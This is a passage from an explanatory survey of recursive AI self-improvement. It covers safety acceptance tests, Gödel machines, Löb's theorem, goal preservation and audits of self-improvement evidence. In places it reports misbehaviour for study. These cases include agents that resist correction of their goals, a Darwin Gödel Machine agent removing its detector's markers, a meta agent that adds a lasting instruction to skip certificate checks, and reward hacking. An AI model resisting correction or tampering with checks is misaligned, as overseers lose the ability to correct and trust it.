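The most direct reply is to make safety part of the acceptance test. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, did this in a loop whose purpose is to make a model safer. In each round, the system attacks the current model with several methods, collects the attacks that work and tries out ways of training on them. It accepts a new model only if

g > 0,  C(new) ≥ C(first) − ε,  F(new) ≥ F(first) − ε

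where g is the drop in the success rate of attacks since the current model, C is the share of harmless requests that a model fully answers, F is its score for following instructions, and ε is a small allowance. Comparing C and F with the first model, not the latest one, prevents small losses from adding up over the rounds.

Each of the four models in the experiment passed this test one to three times, after which no new candidate passed. The average success rate of an attack method not used in training fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. The share of harmless requests answered rose for two models and fell by 2.8 points for the other two. But one model, Ministral 3 14B, dropped from 71.2% to 66.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 73.4% to 70.1% on a general knowledge test. The acceptance test included neither evaluation, so it couldn't prevent these losses.

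A loop meant to improve skill needs the reverse of this rule, one that requires a gain in performance and limits any loss of safety. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a rule under which a new version must improve by a set amount on held-out tasks, reach a minimum safety score and add no more than a set amount of risk. The new version can't change the thresholds or the tests. Such a rule would reject an agent whose refusal rate had fallen from 99% to 54%, but smaller losses are harder to detect. To be 95% confident that an agent complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests, a tester must see it refuse all of about 300 varied requests, and must repeat the test for every update. Pu and colleagues report that studies of systems that revise their own improvement methods have so far focused more on gains in capability than on whether safeguards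 survive.

A threshold also works only if someone has thought of the right tests. Pope's agenda suggests a way to look for unexpected changes: collect many responses from the old and new versions, group them by content, and see which groups come mostly from one version. If 90% of the responses that praise geese come from the new version, the update has probably changed its attitude to geese, a change no one would have written a test for.

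Another reply is to train safeguards that hold up in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is different from facing a dilemma. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but didn't help on separate audits. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is less optimistic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In both accounts, training on cases close to a test can fail to improve behavior elsewhere. A self-improving system that practiced on its failed safety tests until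 it passed could therefore still be unsafe in other situations, so some of the safety tests have to be unlike anything it trained on.

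## Proving that a successor is better and keeps its goals

Tests can miss an ability that nobody thought to check, and a change that passes them can do harm many rounds later. A proof could cover every case, including the later rounds, so researchers have studied systems that change themselves only after proving that the change is good. These systems are mostly theoretical, but the theory shows what a guarantee would require and why a system has trouble providing one for its own successor.

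### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) proposed in *Gödel Machines*, is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be any existing learning method, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, together with a proof that running this program is worthwhile.

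"Worthwhile" refers to a utility function, u. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at step T:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the average over possible futures, given the current state of the machine and its environment.

A proof starts from axioms, the statements that the machine takes as given. Some describe the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory. Others define the rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads "11". The rest cover the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function, known facts about the environment, and the machine's initial contents, including the proof searcher's own code. The axioms can describe this code because a program can contain a full description of itself, just as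 some programs can print their own text.

The searcher can add a line to a proof in only three ways: by stating an axiom, by applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or by recording what part of the memory currently contains. It can't insert a false step, so nothing else has to check the proof. The search succeeds when the last line is a target theorem:

u(switch at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

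The left side is the utility if the machine runs the rewriting program at time t₁, and the right side is the utility if it leaves its code alone and keeps searching. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because recognizing the theorem takes time. If enough time remains, the machine sets a bit, the switch, from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to the rewriting program.

Suppose a rewrite would bring an expected reward of 500 and continuing the search would bring 480. The target theorem is then true, and the machine switches if it finds a proof. But if the searcher would probably find a much better rewrite tomorrow, continuing might bring 590. In that case the theorem is false, and the machine should keep searching.

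Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the utility function can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Under these conditions, and given the axioms and searcher the machine started with, any rewrite it makes is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would have found later. The axioms also have to be true of the machine's world, since consistent axioms can still lead to a false conclusion. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but the new program needn't be the best possible one.

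The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine and takes almost no time to install, a short proof may be enough.

### Rewriting the proof searcher

The initial searcher tries out programs that write proofs and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of about 10⁻²⁰, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. A machine with a fixed searcher could never remove this slowdown. Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown of Marcus Hutter's earlier designs, which have fixed searchers, at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The Gödel machine may replace its searcher with a faster one if it can prove that the replacement is worthwhile.

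A machine that can rewrite the part that approves rewrites could later approve something destructive. Schmidhuber answers that the proof of the first rewrite must already take later ones into account, because utility includes everything that follows from the switch. A single proof therefore covers improvements to the improver, improvements to those improvements and so on, which is meant to end the regress of improvers. For the same reason, the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better according to the present one, so the prospect of huge rewards under a new function doesn't by itself justify the change. The machine may even delete its proof searcher if the best it can do is press a lever forever, because further searching would waste time.

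No one has built a full Gödel machine. One limit is that the machine has to ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, however good they are, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Limited time is a more practical problem, and Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a designer should supply so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

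Better automated provers would help find proofs, but they would not help write the axioms. *Self-Harness*, for example, includes an instruction to test a patch before submitting it. Proving in advance that this instruction would help would require axioms that describe how the language model responds to it and what bugs the model will encounter.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores instead of proof. This gives up certainty, and it also measures only how well the new agent does its tasks now, whereas the target theorem counts everything a rewrite leads to. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues identify a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement.

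### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Before a machine that acts on proofs installs a successor that does the same, it has to determine whether it can trust the successor's proofs. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 restricts this kind of trust.

Let T be a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". It seems harmless for T to contain the principle "if T proves P, then P is true", or □P → P, for every statement P. Löb's theorem is that

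if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it already proves P. When P is "0 = 1", this statement becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to saying that T never proves it, which means that T is consistent. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

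The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that T proves □P → P. It uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then P."

1. Suppose that T proves S. T can check proofs, so it also proves that it proves S.
2. S states that P follows if T proves S. Combining S with the result of step 1, T proves P.
3. By the assumption, if T proves P, then P is true. So P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 lead from "T proves S" to P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then P", which is S.
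5. T has now proved S, so it can also prove that it has. S and this fact together give P.

### Why an agent can't approve a successor like itself

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem creates a problem for self-modifying agents and called it the Löbian obstacle. They were studying tiling, in which each version of an agent passes its important properties on to the next.

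*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a clear version of the problem. Its agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The problem arises when the suggestion is to install a successor that works in the same way, with the same axioms and a default that is at least as good.

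The agent doesn't know what the successor will observe or do, but it can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will either take its default action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good. The first case causes no trouble. In the second, the agent has to infer "this action is at least as good" from "T proves that this action is at least as good" for every action the successor might take.

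Löb's theorem restricts this step, which is possible in T for a given action only if T already proves that the action is at least as good as the default. For the step to be possible for all actions, T would have to prove that the default is the worst choice in every situation, which is usually false. The agent therefore has to reject the successor, even though the successor uses the same safeguard. The designers could justify building the first agent because they believed that T's proofs were correct, but the agent can't use that argument for its successor.

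An agent can't avoid the problem by predicting each of a smarter successor's actions and checking them one by one. If it could predict those actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, explain this in a report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They call it the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and use "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a successor whose actions the agent can't predict. They think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but consider proofs the best available model of such abstract reasoning.

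According to their 2014 paper, the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, which can't show that a successor with the same axioms is trustworthy. The target theorem also requires the machine to prove that a particular rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, and it can't do this either. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, so if the machine's own axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later approve any rewrite, including the best possible one by luck. The machine can't rule this out. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes consistent axioms, but the machine can't prove that its own are consistent.

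### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest remedy, adding the missing trust to T as an axiom, makes T inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an informal example. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its future self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will be pressed later. The agent reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox, and a solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid it too.

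One approach gives each successor weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the principle that T₀'s proofs are correct, T₂ adds the same principle for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the principle that T₆'s proofs are correct. But after seven rewrites the system has reached T₀ and can't justify another in this way. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number.

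Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound sets of axioms, each of which trusts the next, so the rewrites need never stop. The trust covers only claims that a condition a computer can check holds at every step, such as "The system has not destroyed the world by step n" for every n. The sequence doesn't provide the trust that leads to procrastination, because "The button is pressed at some step" is not a claim of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of total rewards into the required form if later rewards count for less. They still describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

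Another approach uses probabilities instead of proofs. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox also arises in this system, in almost the same form.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, also assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats a probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true. The prices must not allow any efficient betting strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A system that meets this condition comes to rely on its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a claim a probability of at least 70%, it would give the claim about that much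 now.

This avoids the step that Löb's theorem blocks, because the system never has to prove that its later beliefs are true. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, so the system can still be badly wrong about the rewrite it is currently considering. The guarantee also concerns beliefs, whereas a tiling agent has to trust the actions of a successor that may have a different design. The known method for computing the probabilities is far too slow to use.

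Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners, but he hadn't shown that such agents tile. Their results cover several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it received its current information. Current language models don't choose actions this way.

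The shortage of good test problems may also have slowed the work. A summary of a MIRI workshop, *Vingean Reflection*, calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory", although they solve both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Without further examples on which these solutions fail, researchers found it hard to see what was wrong with them.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

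A successor can be more capable and still pursue a different goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system has a reason to prevent this, even if no one programmed it to preserve its goal. Whatever the goal is, it is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system pursue it too. For example, an agent whose goal is to win chess games can expect to win fewer if it turns into one without that goal.

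Standard theories of rational action can't express this argument, because they treat the agent as separate from its environment, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) let the agent change itself. Each action combines an ordinary move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function for the next step.

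They imagine a chess program that receives a reward for winning and discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
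- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing the moves.
- A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but takes into account that the changed agent will choose the moves.

Suppose the program wins 60% of its games now and would win 5% after the change, because it would no longer try. Each game counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a reward of 1 per game is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in total. The three agents would estimate the value of the two options as follows.

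| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal function because the new one rates every position as perfect. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving that rating. The ignorant agent has no reason to change itself but could damage itself by accident, because it expects to play just as well after any change.

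"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its own estimate, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in all the situations the agent actually reaches. If a new policy acted worse in a situation that could arise, adopting it would lower expected utility, so an optimal agent wouldn't adopt it. The same argument then applies to each later change. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. The new theorem covers all optimal policies and still allows harmless changes, such as faster code that chooses the same actions.

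This supports Omohundro's argument, but only for an agent that foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its present goal. Protecting the goal is also a problem if the goal is wrong, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. It may also prefer to keep its current guess about what people want, even if the designers meant it to go on learning.

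The theorem doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with the input to its utility function either. The chess agent might keep its goal but alter the chess program to report a win after every game. Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar when it removed the markers its detector relied on.

### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent always makes the best choice. Tětek and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They let the agent change itself without restriction, because any limit on the damage in that worst case also holds for agents with less freedom. They find that if an agent sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one, self-modification can make its performance deteriorate exponentially.

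For example, suppose again that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and that the agent may choose any action whose total value is within 1% of the maximum. It could install a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and then does nothing forever. Everything after step 44 makes up 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.97%, of the total value today, so this choice is within the allowed 1%.

An agent that can't change itself has to choose again at step 45. If it did nothing from then on, it would lose all the remaining value, far more than 1%, so it keeps working. Even if it made the largest permitted error at every step, its total loss would never exceed 10% of the maximum. The self-modifying agent has handed the later choices to a successor that doesn't share its standard. The loss it can accept today, as a share of the value remaining when the harm occurs, is 1% divided by 0.9ᵗ after t steps.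 That is 2.9% after 10 steps, 8.2% after 20 steps and all of it after 44 steps.

In Tětek and colleagues' analysis, the harm doesn't grow in this way if the agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, an inaccurate model of its environment or the wrong discount for later rewards.

### Two learned systems with no written goal

Most of today's self-improving loops consist of language models that edit or train one another, and these theorems don't apply to them directly. A Gödel machine stores its utility function as a formula and can use it to compare futures, but nobody knows how to read such a formula from a language model's weights. The evaluator uses a benchmark score to judge the model, but the model itself may not pursue that score. "The successor keeps its goal" therefore has no exact meaning for such a model, and researchers can only compare how the old and new versions behave.

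Omohundro's argument also changes when one system modifies another. It implies that a secondary system with goals has a reason to make the primary system serve them, even if the primary system's goals are different. The primary system has its own reason to resist, but this makes little difference if a training rule changes its weights regardless. The two systems' goals may differ even if both start as copies of one model, because they may be trained for different objectives, as R-Zero's teacher and student are.

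The assumption of foresight also fails. Qi and colleagues found that training models on everyday instructions made them less likely to refuse harmful requests, which someone reading the examples would be unlikely to predict. SEAL is close to Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, because its reward did not account for older knowledge that a self-edit might erase.

These loops don't require proofs, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them from installing a successor, but they lack the Gödel machine's guarantee about later changes. A test result describes one version under one procedure, and Pu and colleagues warn that changing the improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier checks. They cite an experiment in which some of the benchmark tasks given to Hyperagents used self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects. The meta agent added a lasting instruction to skip certificate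 checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

The procrastination paradox could also arise without formal proofs, since the agent in the example needs only enough trust in its successor's reasoning. Each version of a learned system might skip a slow safety check because it expects the next version to run it. A fixed rule that no version can install a successor until the check is complete would prevent this.

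Proof could still help with parts of such a system. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need very high confidence in some property of a successor's source code. A harness is ordinary code, so a designer might be able to prove that no command the model issues can change the evaluator's files. The proof would hold whatever the model had learned, as long as the axioms describe the computer correctly. It would not cover how the model uses the commands it is allowed to issue.

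## Whether an improved improver speeds up later improvement

Current self-improving systems can't prove that a rewritten improver is better than the old one, so researchers have to test whether it is. The result matters because I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion depends on better systems also being better at building their successors.

### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test gives the old and revised secondary systems identical copies of the primary system and the same total budget, then compares what they produce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a swap test.

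A rising task score doesn't show that the improver has got better, because the improver and the system it works on change together. Suppose that two primary systems, A and B, both score zero, and that any improver can add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good. A better improver can also look worse than its predecessor if the predecessor has already made the easy gains. To compare improvers, both have to start from identical systems, because systems with the same score, like A and B, can differ in how much they can be improved.

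Many researchers instead run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. After the first round, the two improvers are working on different systems, so this measures only whether letting the improver change improves results over a whole run. In *SelfSearch* (2026), freezing the improver lowered average success on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records of earlier rounds had a similar effect, lowering it by 2.1 and 2.9 points.

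### The Hyperagents transfer test

Zhang and colleagues measure an improver's ability with a number they call improvement@k. The improver gets a starting agent and k rounds in which to produce better ones. Then

improvement@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of the starting agent)

where validation tasks, separate from the test, determine which new agent counts as the best. The improver stays frozen during the measurement, so it gets no credit for improving itself along the way.

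The improvers in the test had evolved on paper review and robot reward design. From each of five runs, Zhang and colleagues took the agent whose descendants had improved most within a few steps. They moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The grader receives the problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, and has to predict the grade human experts gave. Each improver had 50 rounds. The table gives medians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

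| What moved to the new task | improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original task agent and meta agent) | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which writes the edits. Zhang and colleagues also moved agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same way. These agents had evolved on the same two earlier tasks with a hand-adapted prompt, and they gained 0.0.

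The most informative comparison is between the first and third rows, because both start from the original task agent. That agent scored 0.0 because it didn't answer in the required format. The evolved improver could therefore turn a broken grader into a working one, which the original improver usually failed to do in 50 rounds. The comparison is weaker evidence about which improver would do better with a grader that already works. The two improvers had the same number of rounds but may not have used the same amount of compute, since an evolved improver may call its language model more often in each round.

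A second experiment tested whether the advantage compounds. This time the meta agents could keep editing themselves, and each run lasted 200 rounds. Runs that began with transferred agents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the original system nearly caught up, the transfer seems to provide an early lead more than a lasting increase in the speed of improvement.

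Zhang and colleagues also gave a transferred meta agent a grader that already worked, the human-designed ProofAutoGrader. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. The gain is useful, but attributing it to the evolved improver would require the same run with the original improver. Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

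### Training the improver's weights

In *Evo²*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved the improver by training its weights. The improver, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes an edit to a harness, reads the test results, and then recommends a revision, a mechanism to borrow from another version, or no further change. A separate copy of the model, without this training, does the tasks.

The reward for an edit is the change in the harness's score. An edit that raises the success rate from 50% to 56% earns 0.06, and one that breaks the harness earns a negative reward. A recommendation earns the score change that results from following it, and recommending no change earns zero. A recommendation is rewarded for a gain only if the logs contain evidence that the added mechanism ran, which makes it harder to earn a reward from a chance rise in the score.

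Xu and colleagues then compared the trained improver with the untrained one, using the same starting harnesses, search procedure and task model. LoCoMo and LongMemEval test memory for long conversations, and the search never used LongMemEval.

| Benchmark | Untrained improver | Trained improver |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 61.8 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| LoCoMo | 47.2 | 56.5 |
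| LongMemEval | 57.1 | 67.7 |

The gain on Polyglot was 16.3 points before rounding and statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the 5-point gain on SWE-bench Verified was not significant (p = 0.086). With an untrained improver, the system scored 61.8% on Polyglot, about the same as the best competing methods, so most of its lead there comes from training the improver.

This is close to a swap test, but the budgets were not equal. As Pu and colleagues point out, the reported budgets leave out the computation used to train the improver. The untrained improver could have tried many more edits with that extra computation. The experiment also compares the improver only before and after one round of training, so it doesn't show whether a second round would help as much as the first.

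### Eight days without supervision

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that the company Weco AI left running for eight days. The primary system is a research agent that edits code to raise a measured score, for example by training a better machine-learning model. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each task, so it can't improve by spending more. The secondary system, a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, rewrites the primary agent's code. A rewrite becomes the new version if it raises the average score on data that the primary agent never sees.

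The loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent on the same tasks. Two repeat runs kept two and four rewrites, respectively.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what happens if a loop keeps every proposal that beats the best score so far, but no proposal makes any real difference. The second score has a one-in-two chance of being the highest yet, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. The three AIDE² runs averaged 4.3. (Some of their proposals crashed and never received a score, so the comparison is rough.)

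Results on tasks outside the search are better evidence. The final agent equaled or beat the human-built one on four other benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. It also had a lower rate of reward hacking, which the search had not selected for. On a separate set of tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors, its rate was 32%, compared with 55% for the starting agent and 39% for the human-built one.

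The final agent pursues several approaches at once instead of always refining the best one, and its prompts are 7 to about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's. It also has a rule meant to guard against lucky scores, but the rule never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it. Another edit repaired a scoring script that marked every test case in a task as failed whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but it could have raised the agent's score without making it a better researcher.

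The eight-day run produced a better research agent, but the same human-built agent wrote all 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues tested an improved agent as the rewriter in a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test. They had AIDE₄₇, the best agent from the first half of the run, do the rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent. Both started with a copy of AIDE₄₇ to improve, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

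The average final score was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, which could mean that AIDE₄₇ is a faster improver. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the results varied widely between runs. They say that doing enough further runs to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

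### The same budget without the loop

A real gain may not show that the improver is useful if spending the same money in a simpler way would have produced it. Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks at $1 per attempt, and a rewritten agent solves 45% at $2 per attempt. Two attempts by the old agent also cost $2, and they solve 1 − 0.7² = 51% of tasks if attempts succeed or fail independently and a reliable test can identify a correct answer. The new agent's $2 also excludes the cost of finding the rewrite.

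Pu and colleagues warn that the advantage of evolving agents over simple search can disappear once both have comparable budgets and feedback. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports one such tie. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the evolved harness succeeded 65.7% of the time and the standard one 64.2%. Their outcomes differed on only four tasks, and the evolved harness succeeded on three of them.

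*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate systems that evolve programs with two simple baselines. The baselines did as well or better in all four areas tested: mathematical bounds, agent design, combinatorial optimization and machine-learning competitions. In agent design, the test scores were so noisy that every automated search picked a design worse than a simple majority vote.

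Simple search does not always perform best. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ideas for training a small language model, 80 at a time. It did better when it could build on the results of earlier batches than when it produced the same number of ideas independently, and the lead appeared as soon as there were earlier results to use. The advantage seems to depend on whether past results contain something later attempts can use.

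*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) distinguishes searches that find a better harness, which will help with future tasks, from searches that only find answers to the evaluation tasks. A total score can hide this difference. The paper compares both kinds of search with repeated and revised attempts under a single budget.

How researchers pick the final result can also favor one method. When Xu and colleagues tested their search with models whose weights they couldn't train, they reported the better of its top two harnesses, but only the top harness of each competing method. With GPT-5-mini, their search led 48.3% to 24.4%, a gap probably too large for that choice to explain. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it led 47.8% to 45.0%, and the choice could account for much of that gap.

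### How often researchers run the right test

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examined how common these weaknesses are by searching the preprint server arXiv for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, up to October 17, 2026. It found 173 papers, of which 114 ran a self-improving loop and claimed an improvement. Ninety of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

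Among the 90, 54 tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing changes. Only 33 compared it with another method given the same budget, and only 20 repeated the whole loop and tested the results independently. Twenty-six claimed to have produced a better improver. This is the evidence they offered:

| Main comparison | Papers |
|---|---|
| Old and new improver, identical start, equal budget | 4 |
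| Old and new improver, identical start, budget not stated as equal | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one over a whole run | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Of the four papers with a proper swap test, three found the new improver better. One of them, MetaRSI, gave the original improver and the revised improver identical copies of the same system. With equal budgets, the original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. In the fourth paper, STOP, the evolved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with weaker models. The positive results are encouraging, but four papers are a small sample, and researchers may be more likely to publish a successful test than a failed one.

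The audit's figures vary in reliability. An AI assistant read the papers first, and an independent human coder checked a sample. When the human coder and the AI assistant disagreed, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In that sample, 41% of papers had properly separate test tasks, compared with 64% of the papers whose coding no person had checked, so the figure of 54 papers is probably too high. The count of swap tests is more dependable because a second coder assessed every paper that claimed a better improver.

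Chen and colleagues also reviewed Hyperagents, but did not count its transfer experiment as a swap test because the experiment moved the task agent along with the meta agent. The November revision of the Hyperagents paper answers this objection by including the run that moved only the meta agent.

### When gains add up and when they run out

Whether improvement accelerates depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. Let the first gain be g, and suppose that each round multiplies the next gain by r. After n rounds, the total is

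g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

for any r other than 1. If r is below 1, the total can never exceed g/(1 − r). If r is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount, and if r is above 1 the gains keep growing. The table shows the total for a first gain of 10.

| Rounds | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 100 | 159.4 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 200 | 572.7 |
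| 50 | 50.0 | 500 | 11,639 |

Suppose the first round of improvement produces a gain of 10, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.8, the total levels off at 50, and most of that comes in the first ten rounds. If r is 1.1, the gains keep growing, and those after the tenth round eventually far exceed all the earlier ones combined. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the second gain would be 8 in one and 11 in the other, and noise could hide that difference.

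A swap test measures only part of r. Suppose it finds that a new improver gets 25% more out of any given system than the old one did, but the remaining improvements have become harder to find, so the same improver would gain 36% less than in the previous round. Then r = 1.25 × 0.64 = 0.8, and progress runs out even though the improver is better. If the remaining improvements yield only 12% less, r = 1.25 × 0.88 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. Acceleration therefore requires the improver to get better by enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

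Some loops slow down very quickly. The audit describes a system for reading electrocardiograms whose gains on outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points over three rounds, so r was 0.23 and then 0.13. Yampolskiy's compiler, which gains 20% on its first pass and 3% on its second, has an r of 0.15. Benchmark scores exaggerate the slowdown somewhat, because they can't go above 100%. The model also measures progress per round rather than per month. If each gain is 10% larger than the last but takes 25% longer, the gain per month falls by 12% each round.

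The AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument about "lossy self-improvement" concerns the size of r. Lambert accepts that AI helps to build better AI, but argues that friction uses up part of each gain before it can contribute to the next. Suppose AI does half the work of a research project ten times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The project then finishes about 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could only double its speed. In the model, such losses reduce r, but stop acceleration only if they are large enough. A 20% loss reduces an r of 1.1 to 0.88, but an r of 1.5 only to 1.2.

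### Evidence from inside a company

The published loops are small compared with an AI company, where models help thousands of people with many kinds of research. Companies have so far supplied little evidence that outsiders can check. In May, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

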